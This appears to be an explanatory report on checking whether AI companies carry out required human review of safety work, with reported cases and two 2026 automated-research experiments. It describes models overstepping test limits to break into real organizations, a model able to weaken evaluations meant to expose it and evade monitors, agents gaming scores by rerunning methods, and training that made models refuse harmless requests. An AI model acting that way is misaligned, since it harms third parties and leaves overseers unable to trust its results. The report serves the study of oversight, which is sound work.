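# Checking whether AI companies carry out required human evaluation of AI safety work

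## What human evaluation of AI safety work is, and how it can be skipped

AI safety work is research, testing and analysis that aim to find or reduce the dangers of an AI system. It includes tests of whether a model would help someone make a weapon, studies of whether it misleads its users, and checks on the code that trains it. People or AI may do this work. A human evaluation step requires a person to judge the work, for example by reading transcripts of a model's conversations, checking an analysis or approving a release. A company's own rules or a law can require this step. In both cases, an outsider has trouble telling whether the company has met the requirement, because an approval looks the same on paper whether the approver spent a week or a minute on the evidence.

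AI already does much of the work that people would have to judge. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that spring that AI was writing about 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. Anthropic gives a lower figure for research and development as a whole, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension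 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

These numbers come from the companies themselves and are uncertain. Anthropic published its 90% in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define "contribution" in the filing and concedes there that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. Pichai now calls the percentage a poor measure, as Mint reported in *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*.

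### One test, from design to release

Suppose a company wants to test whether its new model deceives people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The deception test goes through all four stages before its results reach whoever decides whether to release the model, and a rule could reserve some of the work at each stage for a person.

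Someone first has to decide what counts as deception and how much of it would be too much. A false statement surely counts, but a true one the model chose in order to mislead is a harder case, and so is silence about a failed task. People have kept making these kinds of decisions themselves longer than they have kept doing other parts of the work. In a safety project that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

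Next, an engineer or an AI agent writes the scenarios and the code that runs them. In one scenario, the model might have a sales target and a customer who asks about a defect in the product. A person may have to confirm that an honest model would pass and a dishonest one would fail.

The company then runs the model through the scenarios, perhaps 10,000 times, and stores each conversation as a transcript. Deciding whether the run was sound also requires judgement. Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour, so a low deception rate may mean only that the model detected the test. A reviewer would have to check the transcripts for signs of this.

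Few teams can read 10,000 conversations, so the company may have a second AI model grade them. A person then reads a sample and checks whether they agree with the grades. Someone then summarizes the grades in a claim, such as "the model deceives in one conversation in a thousand, less often than its predecessor". A reviewer may have to check that the data support the claim and that nobody left out runs that undermine it.

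The result ends up in documents that an outsider may be able to read. In a system card, a company reports the tests it ran on a model before release. In a risk report, it argues how dangerous its models are and gives its evidence. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its models and for what must happen when they reach a danger threshold. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it to adding security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability. The deception test would appear as a result in the system card and as evidence in the risk report, and the safety framework would determine whether a bad result delayed the release. The company writes all three documents, so a reader who finds "our staff reviewed the transcripts" in a system card has to take the company's word that the review happened.

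Last, an executive or a committee approves the release decision. Bodkin and colleagues say that large-scale training, internal use and the response to incidents also call for approval. They stress internal use because companies use new models in-house before releasing them to the public.

### Four ways to cut the corner

The simplest way to skip human evaluation is to release a model based on the AI grader's score without anyone reading the transcripts. A deadline can lead a company to do this even without bad intent. Anthropic has warned investors that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

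A company can also hand the step to an AI, though people disagree about whether anything is lost by doing so. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective analysis, it estimated that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site, which skilled engineers had missed. An AI grader can also read all 10,000 transcripts, which no human reviewer will. But about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through, and a grader from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots. Anthropic also warns in its filing that models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways "difficult to detect or remediate". However well an AI check works, it does not satisfy a rule that calls for a person, and a company that reports it as human review has skipped the step.

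A review can also miss problems because its sample is too small. If 10 of the 10,000 conversations contain deception, a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts at random has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of the 10. She would have to read more than 2,000 for a nine-in-ten chance. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, *n* random checks find at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming that failures are independent of one another. Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to plan audits of research teams. If a quarter of the teams' contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if one in twenty would fail, it takes 90. Random reading is therefore a poor way to find rare faults, and reviewers need some cue about where to look.

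The remaining way to skip evaluation is perfunctory approval, in which a human records approval without doing the examination it implies. For example, a reviewer might open the summary, see that the grader has passed the model, and sign. Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written output without understanding it "meaningless", and they observe that the usual description of AI-led work allows it. When Claude "leads" a task, by Anthropic's definition, a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs, but the human could do all of that without understanding the work.

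Laziness is only part of the explanation, because conscientious people also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, notably because the overseers' abilities decay. A reviewer who no longer designs deception tests gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a bad one. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a recent experiment that supports this argument, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a new programming library and found that using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging.

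In experiments in 1996, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for a decision put more effort into verification and showed less automation bias. If this carries over to AI laboratories, it matters whether a named person answers for a review or a team signs collectively. But the experiments predate today's AI by decades, and nobody knows how large the effect would be on a researcher with hundreds of agent-written changes to approve.

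### The oversight gap, and the reason to skip

Chan and colleagues define terms for what is missing in all of these cases. An actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI outputs for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues stress that capacity is not part of this calculation, because a company may have the capacity for oversight and still forgo it, to save money or through negligence.

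Some invented figures make the distinction concrete. The deception test needs a reading of 2,000 transcripts. The company has five reviewers who can each read 100 a day, so in a working week it could cover 2,500. On Monday their manager moves them to a product launch, and they get through 100 in all. The gap is 1,900 transcripts, in a company that could truthfully tell a regulator it had more than enough reviewers. (Real gaps do not reduce to a count like this, since understanding is half of the definition. Chan and colleagues track changes in demand and leave its absolute level alone, because people disagree about how much oversight is worth its cost.)

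Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can free researchers from routine coding, giving them more time to review, and AI agents leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes. But researchers may spend the freed time building stronger models instead. Companies may employ fewer researchers, those who remain may lose touch with the code, and each faces far more output. Bodkin and colleagues expect this volume to overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work that experts cannot follow.

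The volume of work that AI produces also gives a company a commercial reason to skip human review. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development", and later that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" already. The company cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI reduces the time for everything else to zero, the project runs at most five times as fast. Halving the review time would raise that limit to ten times.

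Anthropic was writing about code review, which is a different task from judging a deception test, but both take up the limited time of the same skilled people. Its later study of its own workforce found that AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Inc. Russia reported that one employee in that study described constant pressure to move fast and to use Claude for every task. Competition adds to this pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build the next AI.

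Reviewers at firms outside the AI industry face the same pressure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision, so part of the productivity gain never reached the finished software. Reviewers were apparently doing more work per change. The study is therefore good evidence of pressure on review, but it provides no evidence that firms cut back on review in response.

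A company also has reasons not to skip human evaluation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws that reach a trained model are expensive to remove, because the company has to train the model again. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it does not expect to be able to build successive frontier models safely by AI alone, without meaningful human supervision or understanding. But a delayed release costs money immediately, while a flaw that a careful reader would have found may surface much later or never.

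### Four questions for a verifier

A regulator, auditor or journalist who wants to know whether a company's human checks are real can ask four things, and good evidence gets harder to obtain as the list goes on:

1. Is there a rule that requires a person to judge this work?
2. Did the step happen?
3. Did the person understand the work?
4. Did the step catch errors?

Documents can show whether a rule exists. It may appear in the safety framework or in a permission list, which records the actions AI systems may take and the human approval each one needs. Permission lists are among the measures that Chan and colleagues propose. The rule's wording also matters, because if it requires only that "staff review the results", a company can comply by reading ten transcripts out of 10,000.

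A verifier needs internal company records showing who opened which transcripts, when, and for how long to check whether the human evaluation took place. The verifier can use these records to detect a skipped evaluation, but can detect one handed to an AI only if the records distinguish a person from an agent working under that person's account. The records don't reveal a perfunctory approval, because someone did open the file and sign.

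Nobody can reliably tell from a log whether a reviewer understood the work, so someone has to question the reviewer. The examiner needs to know the work well enough to recognise a rehearsed answer, and the company has to be willing to let the examiner in. Bodkin and colleagues propose such oral examinations, which they call comprehension audits.

The last question is separate because even a reviewer who understands the work can miss a fault when she is tired or hurried. It is also the hardest to answer from ordinary records. If a year of reviews turned up no errors, there may have been none or the reviewers may have missed them, and the records would be identical in both cases. A verifier can tell which happened only by knowing how many errors there were to find. One way is to add known defects, called planted test items, to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch, though invented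 defects may be easier to spot than real ones. The other is to wait for real faults to come to light and trace them back to the review where they were missed, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

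## Reported cases of skipped or shortened human checks

Outsiders know of only a handful of cases in which an AI company skipped, shortened or overrode a human check. Most of what they know comes from the companies themselves or from people who have fallen out with them. In the oldest cases, two companies had agreed that a board would review new models before release. The more recent cases seldom involve a clear rule, so the best available standard for judging them is what the company expected of its staff or later wished they had done.

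### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

In 2021 the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they defined capability levels that trigger a review of a model before its first release or before anyone builds it into a product, and the review includes finding out what the model can do. Microsoft says the companies have used this process for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

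Microsoft tested GPT-4 in 2022 on Bing users in India who did not know about the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Microsoft reportedly ran the test against OpenAI's advice and without the safety board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not told the directors, according to an earlier account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft first denied the story and later confirmed it.

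In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified about the test at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. TechCrunch counts the Indian deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety is better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded.

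This is the closest known case to a clear breach of a rule. But according to the reports, Microsoft made the decision, against OpenAI's advice. A review board can hold a model back only if whoever runs the servers waits for the board's decision.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays, with the caveat "if accurate", Farrow's account that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the approvals for the most controversial features did not exist. If the account is accurate, a single request for documentation was enough to expose a false claim of approval, but Toner could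 make that request because she was a director, and a journalist or customer would not have had the same access.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is about whether the safety board had to review it. In a video deposition that lawyers played at the trial, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". According to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), which reproduces a report by The Verge, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Futurism's *Under Oath* gives the same account of the exchange.

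Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati, who complained only of a false statement about whether a model needed a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to an expert witness, David Schizer, who replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume those facts, so Schizer's answer is not evidence that the release skipped a review.

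Nearly everyone involved has something to gain. Musk's xAI competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has argued that his lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati has since co-founded her own AI company. But she called her criticism "completely management related", according to TechYes, and said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). These statements make a grudge a less likely explanation for her testimony, which she gave under oath.

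If Murati had taken Altman at his word, the safety board's files would have contained no review of the model, and an auditor reading them would have had no reason to expect one. To find out whether a company carried out its required checks, an auditor therefore needs a list of the models that might have needed review and a record of every decision to exempt one, including who made it.

### Days where there had been months

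In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays the report, in which a current tester called the change "reckless" and said the company should be more cautious at this stage. City AM links the cut to OpenAI's competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

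The five hypothetical reviewers of the deception test can together read 2,500 transcripts in a working week, or about 65,000 in six months. A company that cuts testing from six months to one week would need 26 times as many readers to keep the amount of human reading constant. Otherwise it has to leave more to automated graders or accept that people read less. The reported figures do not show which of these OpenAI did. In May 2025 the company wrote that its internal experts "spend significant time" with each new model before launch, but did not say how many hours.

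The time testers have with a model only limits how much checking they can do. Testers who have a model for six months may have left it alone for most of that time. GPT-4 was also a new generation of model, and a smaller update may need less work. The report is therefore good evidence that OpenAI gave testers less time, and that at least one of them thought it was too little. It is weaker evidence of how much checking people did under either schedule.

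### The GPT-4o update, and the testers who were uneasy about it

OpenAI described the next case itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that the update had been through. Automated tests scored the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked with it at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations checked for serious harms. The last step was an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared how people responded to it.

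The automated tests mostly looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and it now says that "this was the wrong call".

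How OpenAI trained the update helps explain why the figures misled it. In reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests, the last test before launch, also measured thumbs ratings, among other things. Their results therefore reflected much the same preference that had helped cause the sycophancy, and could hardly have exposed the problem.

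Testers carried out a real check in this case. They reported a concern about the model, and the company overruled them. An auditor who looked only at whether each stage of the review took place would have found nothing missing. The testers had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the withdrawal, it committed to blocking launches over problems of this kind, even if the evidence is only qualitative and A/B results look good. To see whether it keeps that commitment, an outsider would need to know how often testers have objected since then and what happened each time.

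The sycophancy became apparent once people used the updated model. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, changed the model's system prompt late on the Sunday and started a full rollback on the Monday. Outsiders learned of the testers' unease because the company published it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, but it relies on the company's own account and on public remarks by two employees. If OpenAI had written only that a bad update slipped through, critics could have complained about the faulty model but would have had no evidence that anyone had noticed a problem before release.

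### A model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. This may have done no harm, but a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such access to influence the tests that are supposed to expose it.

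Suppose the deception test crashes on one scenario in fifty, and the model being tested writes the fix. The fix might drop those scenarios or count them as passed. An engineer short of time sees that the test now runs to the end and approves the change. A human review has formally taken place, but the engineer does not know that the test has become easier.

Anthropic gives two reasons to think the risk was small with Opus 4.6. It believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular, since some of that evidence presumably comes from evaluations that the model helped to repair, but Anthropic also studied the model's internal workings and watched its behaviour in pilot deployments. However, Anthropic reports in the same document that Opus 4.6 has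 become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors, which is a reason to have a person read the repairs.

People did judge the model at several other points. Specialist teams wrote a report on its capabilities, the separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticized the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which level of safeguards applied. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Its benchmark scores had become too high to rule this out easily, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed it could. Human judgement thus counted for more in the final decision, while the model did more of the work that the decision was based on. The people making that decision had to trust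 that someone on their staff had understood the model's repairs.

Anthropic does not present any of this as a breach of its rules. It warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", which leaves open whether any team did so this time. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing mitigations. The disclosure is useful to outsiders mainly because it gives them a question to ask other companies, which have the same reasons to use their models this way.

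### Break-ins that went unnoticed from April to July

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations, and that the earliest incidents dated to April.

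All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

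The transcripts contained plain-language evidence that something had gone wrong, and a person reading them would not have needed rare skill to see it. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, then reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation.

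The main difficulty was finding the relevant transcripts. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and identified six that were part of three incidents. Reading 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have given a reviewer about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and a 90% chance would have required reading about 45,000. Anthropic, however, knew to look for signs of internet access. It found suspicious transcripts on the day it started and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

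Anthropic says that it carried out the review with Irregular, but not whether people or AI models read the transcripts. At 100 transcripts a day, a rate chosen only for illustration, one person would need about 1,410 working days to read all 141,006. Software or an AI model almost certainly did most of the searching, and people then read what it found. That may well be the best method, but "we reviewed 141,006 runs" would then mean that the runs were searched, and readers can't tell from it how many a person judged.

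It is also only partly clear why nobody had looked sooner. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection. It concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It is unclear from these admissions how many transcripts anyone read between April and July, whose job it was to read them, or whether a deadline or an assumption that the tests were harmless prevented closer review. No outside party raised an alarm either. PyPI's own security systems removed the package, but the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

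Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It contrasts its "proactive" review with OpenAI's case. The word is fair in that no victim had complained, but Anthropic acknowledges, and Fortune (2026) also reported, that a competitor's earlier admission prompted the review. The company has promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter vendor checks, and it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

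Another incident from the same weeks was noticed much sooner. On 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, began a cybersecurity evaluation in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). They identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another company's. The institute took three days to notice the kind of problem that Anthropic and Irregular had missed for about three months, because an alarm on network traffic gave staff something specific to investigate. However, the institute did not tell OpenAI about the incident until 3 August.

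By then OpenAI had received another notice, this one from Irregular, which told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website in a misconfigured test, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own findings two days earlier. The dates suggest, but do not prove, that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, and that Anthropic's search led to the discovery of an incident OpenAI had not known about.

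### How the lapses came to light

| Lapse | How insiders found it | How the public learned of it | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | A director heard of it informally | Press investigations, then court testimony | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it, according to Madhyamam |
| GPT-4 enhancements without approval, 2022 | A director asked for the documents | Press investigations | Reported by IBTimes UK with a caveat |
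| False claim that a model needed no board review | An executive checked with the general counsel | Testimony in a lawsuit | Sworn, according to TechYes; whether a release skipped review is in dispute |
| Testing time cut at OpenAI, 2025 | Testers experienced it | Testers spoke to a newspaper | Press report, relayed by City AM |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o, 2025 | Users' reactions after release | Company's own account | Admitted by OpenAI |
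| Opus 4.6 used to debug its own tests, 2026 | Staff did it themselves | System card | Disclosed by Anthropic as a risk, not a breach |
| Break-ins during tests, 2026 | Search of old transcripts after a competitor's disclosure | Company's own account | Admitted by Anthropic |

No regulator or outside auditor uncovered any of these seven cases. Four became public because insiders talked to reporters or testified under oath, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters for verifying human checks. The companies published the other three themselves. People inside the companies sometimes found the problem easily, using access that outsiders lack. Toner did so by requesting documents, Murati by talking to a lawyer, and Anthropic by searching for a day.

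These cases don't establish how often human checks are skipped or shortened. If half of all lapses come to light, the seven known cases imply about 14 in total; if one in a hundred does, they imply about 700. Nobody has a sound estimate of that fraction. Only Anthropic's search reported a total, with six incidents in 141,006 runs, but that figure measures how often a model broke into a real system or tried to, not how often a person failed to read a transcript. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly cautioned that the two July disclosures, made within nine days, do not establish an industry pattern.

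The table also doesn't show which company is the most careless. Five of the seven cases concern OpenAI, which has been through a boardroom revolt and a trial in which its executives testified under oath. The other two are included because Anthropic published them. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear, which could mean that their checks were sound or that nobody reported any failures.

The table also has no cases of perfunctory approval. A reviewer who signs without reading may not consider this a lapse, and so may not admit it or leak it.

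## Which evaluation tasks should stay with people

People cannot judge everything that AI produces in safety work, so a rule requiring human evaluation must specify which judgements people have to make themselves. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 are relevant to that choice. In one, AI agents worked on open research questions, and experts rejected the results. In the other, agents tried to raise a numerical score on ten problems and succeeded on all of them.

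### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not find the answers online. The team asked the researchers who had written each paper, and had spent months on its question, to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One paper is about whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about finding an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

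Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. During the runs, the team stepped in only to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The graders used a scale of 1 to 6. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute gave the paper on personality traits a 2, a rejection. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the paper on the alarm a 1, a strong rejection.

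Nguyen objected mainly to the reasoning. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also thought the agent's alternative alarm repeated earlier work, and found that two parts of the paper described it differently. Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand, and that its main measure was potentially circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. A model trained on cheerful text may use more cheerful words even if little else about it has changed.

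None of these faults would make a program crash, and the agents supplied code for reproducing every result. Both papers would probably have passed a check limited to whether the experiments ran and the figures matched.

An AI reviewer did better. Each agent could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer pointed out that six failed statistics do not prove that nothing works, and asked how a fixed word list could measure wordiness rather than topic. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts' decision. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents that wrote them cited that verdict in their final reports.

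An automated grader therefore found many of the problems the experts objected to, but a company that relied on the most lenient tool could have let the early drafts through. We also can't judge how accurate the AI reviews are from this experiment, because both papers were bad and, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the reviewer may reject everything.

The two agents made poor use of the criticism they got. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, and neither started again. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs lacked someone to decide that a criticism was fatal.

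Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work, had their own answers to the same questions, and are co-authors of the study. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The team published the reviews so others can check them. When the team repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found most of the same weaknesses, although that agent made better use of real data. The team plans further runs with stronger models, which may do better.

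### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a goal that a computer can score. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, and for each one picked a small open model that showed it. Five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train the misbehaviour out. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

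The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests, for each failure. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. To combine several benchmarks, they used the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares of the gap closed and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average gives 60%, but the geometric mean gives zero, so an agent could not score well by fixing the easiest test and ignoring the others.

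The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. An automated audit, in which an AI model invents scenarios and grades how the trained model behaves in them, showed improvement on almost every failure.

People did much of their checking before the agents started. They chose the failures and the benchmarks, and read about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark. They checked that the answer key was right and that bad scores came from misbehaviour rather than from the model misunderstanding the question.

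A further experiment shows how much that choice mattered. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Using a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests, caused another problem, because it rewarded models for refusing more of everything. Some methods lowered compliance with harmless requests to as little as 6%, when the required minimum was 58%, and only a separate limit on refusals excluded them. The agents had improved the score as intended, and someone had to check more than the score to discover that it rewarded the wrong behavior.

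The check on the model's general abilities was also loose. A method usually failed it only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten methods passed. Chen and colleagues report this and say that the check rules out only a collapse. Someone still has to decide whether a more honest model that follows instructions less well is an improvement.

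AI did most of the checking for cheating. One monitor read each method's code before it could run. Another searched the agents' records afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the code and confirmed the cheating, and the agents ran on the same model. The 39 cases therefore include only cheating that this model could recognize, and nobody knows how much it missed.

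Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw a result, while the agents could see their scores, drop what failed and try again. Some human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's general abilities, a fault that an agent could have corrected on its next attempt.

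The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores with normally distributed random errors, the top score would on average be too high by more than two and a half standard deviations. The 28 also may not represent the field's best, since researchers at leading companies have more time and resources to develop ideas.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Where a good score exists, people seem to add little by suggesting methods, and their effort is better spent on making sure the score is good.

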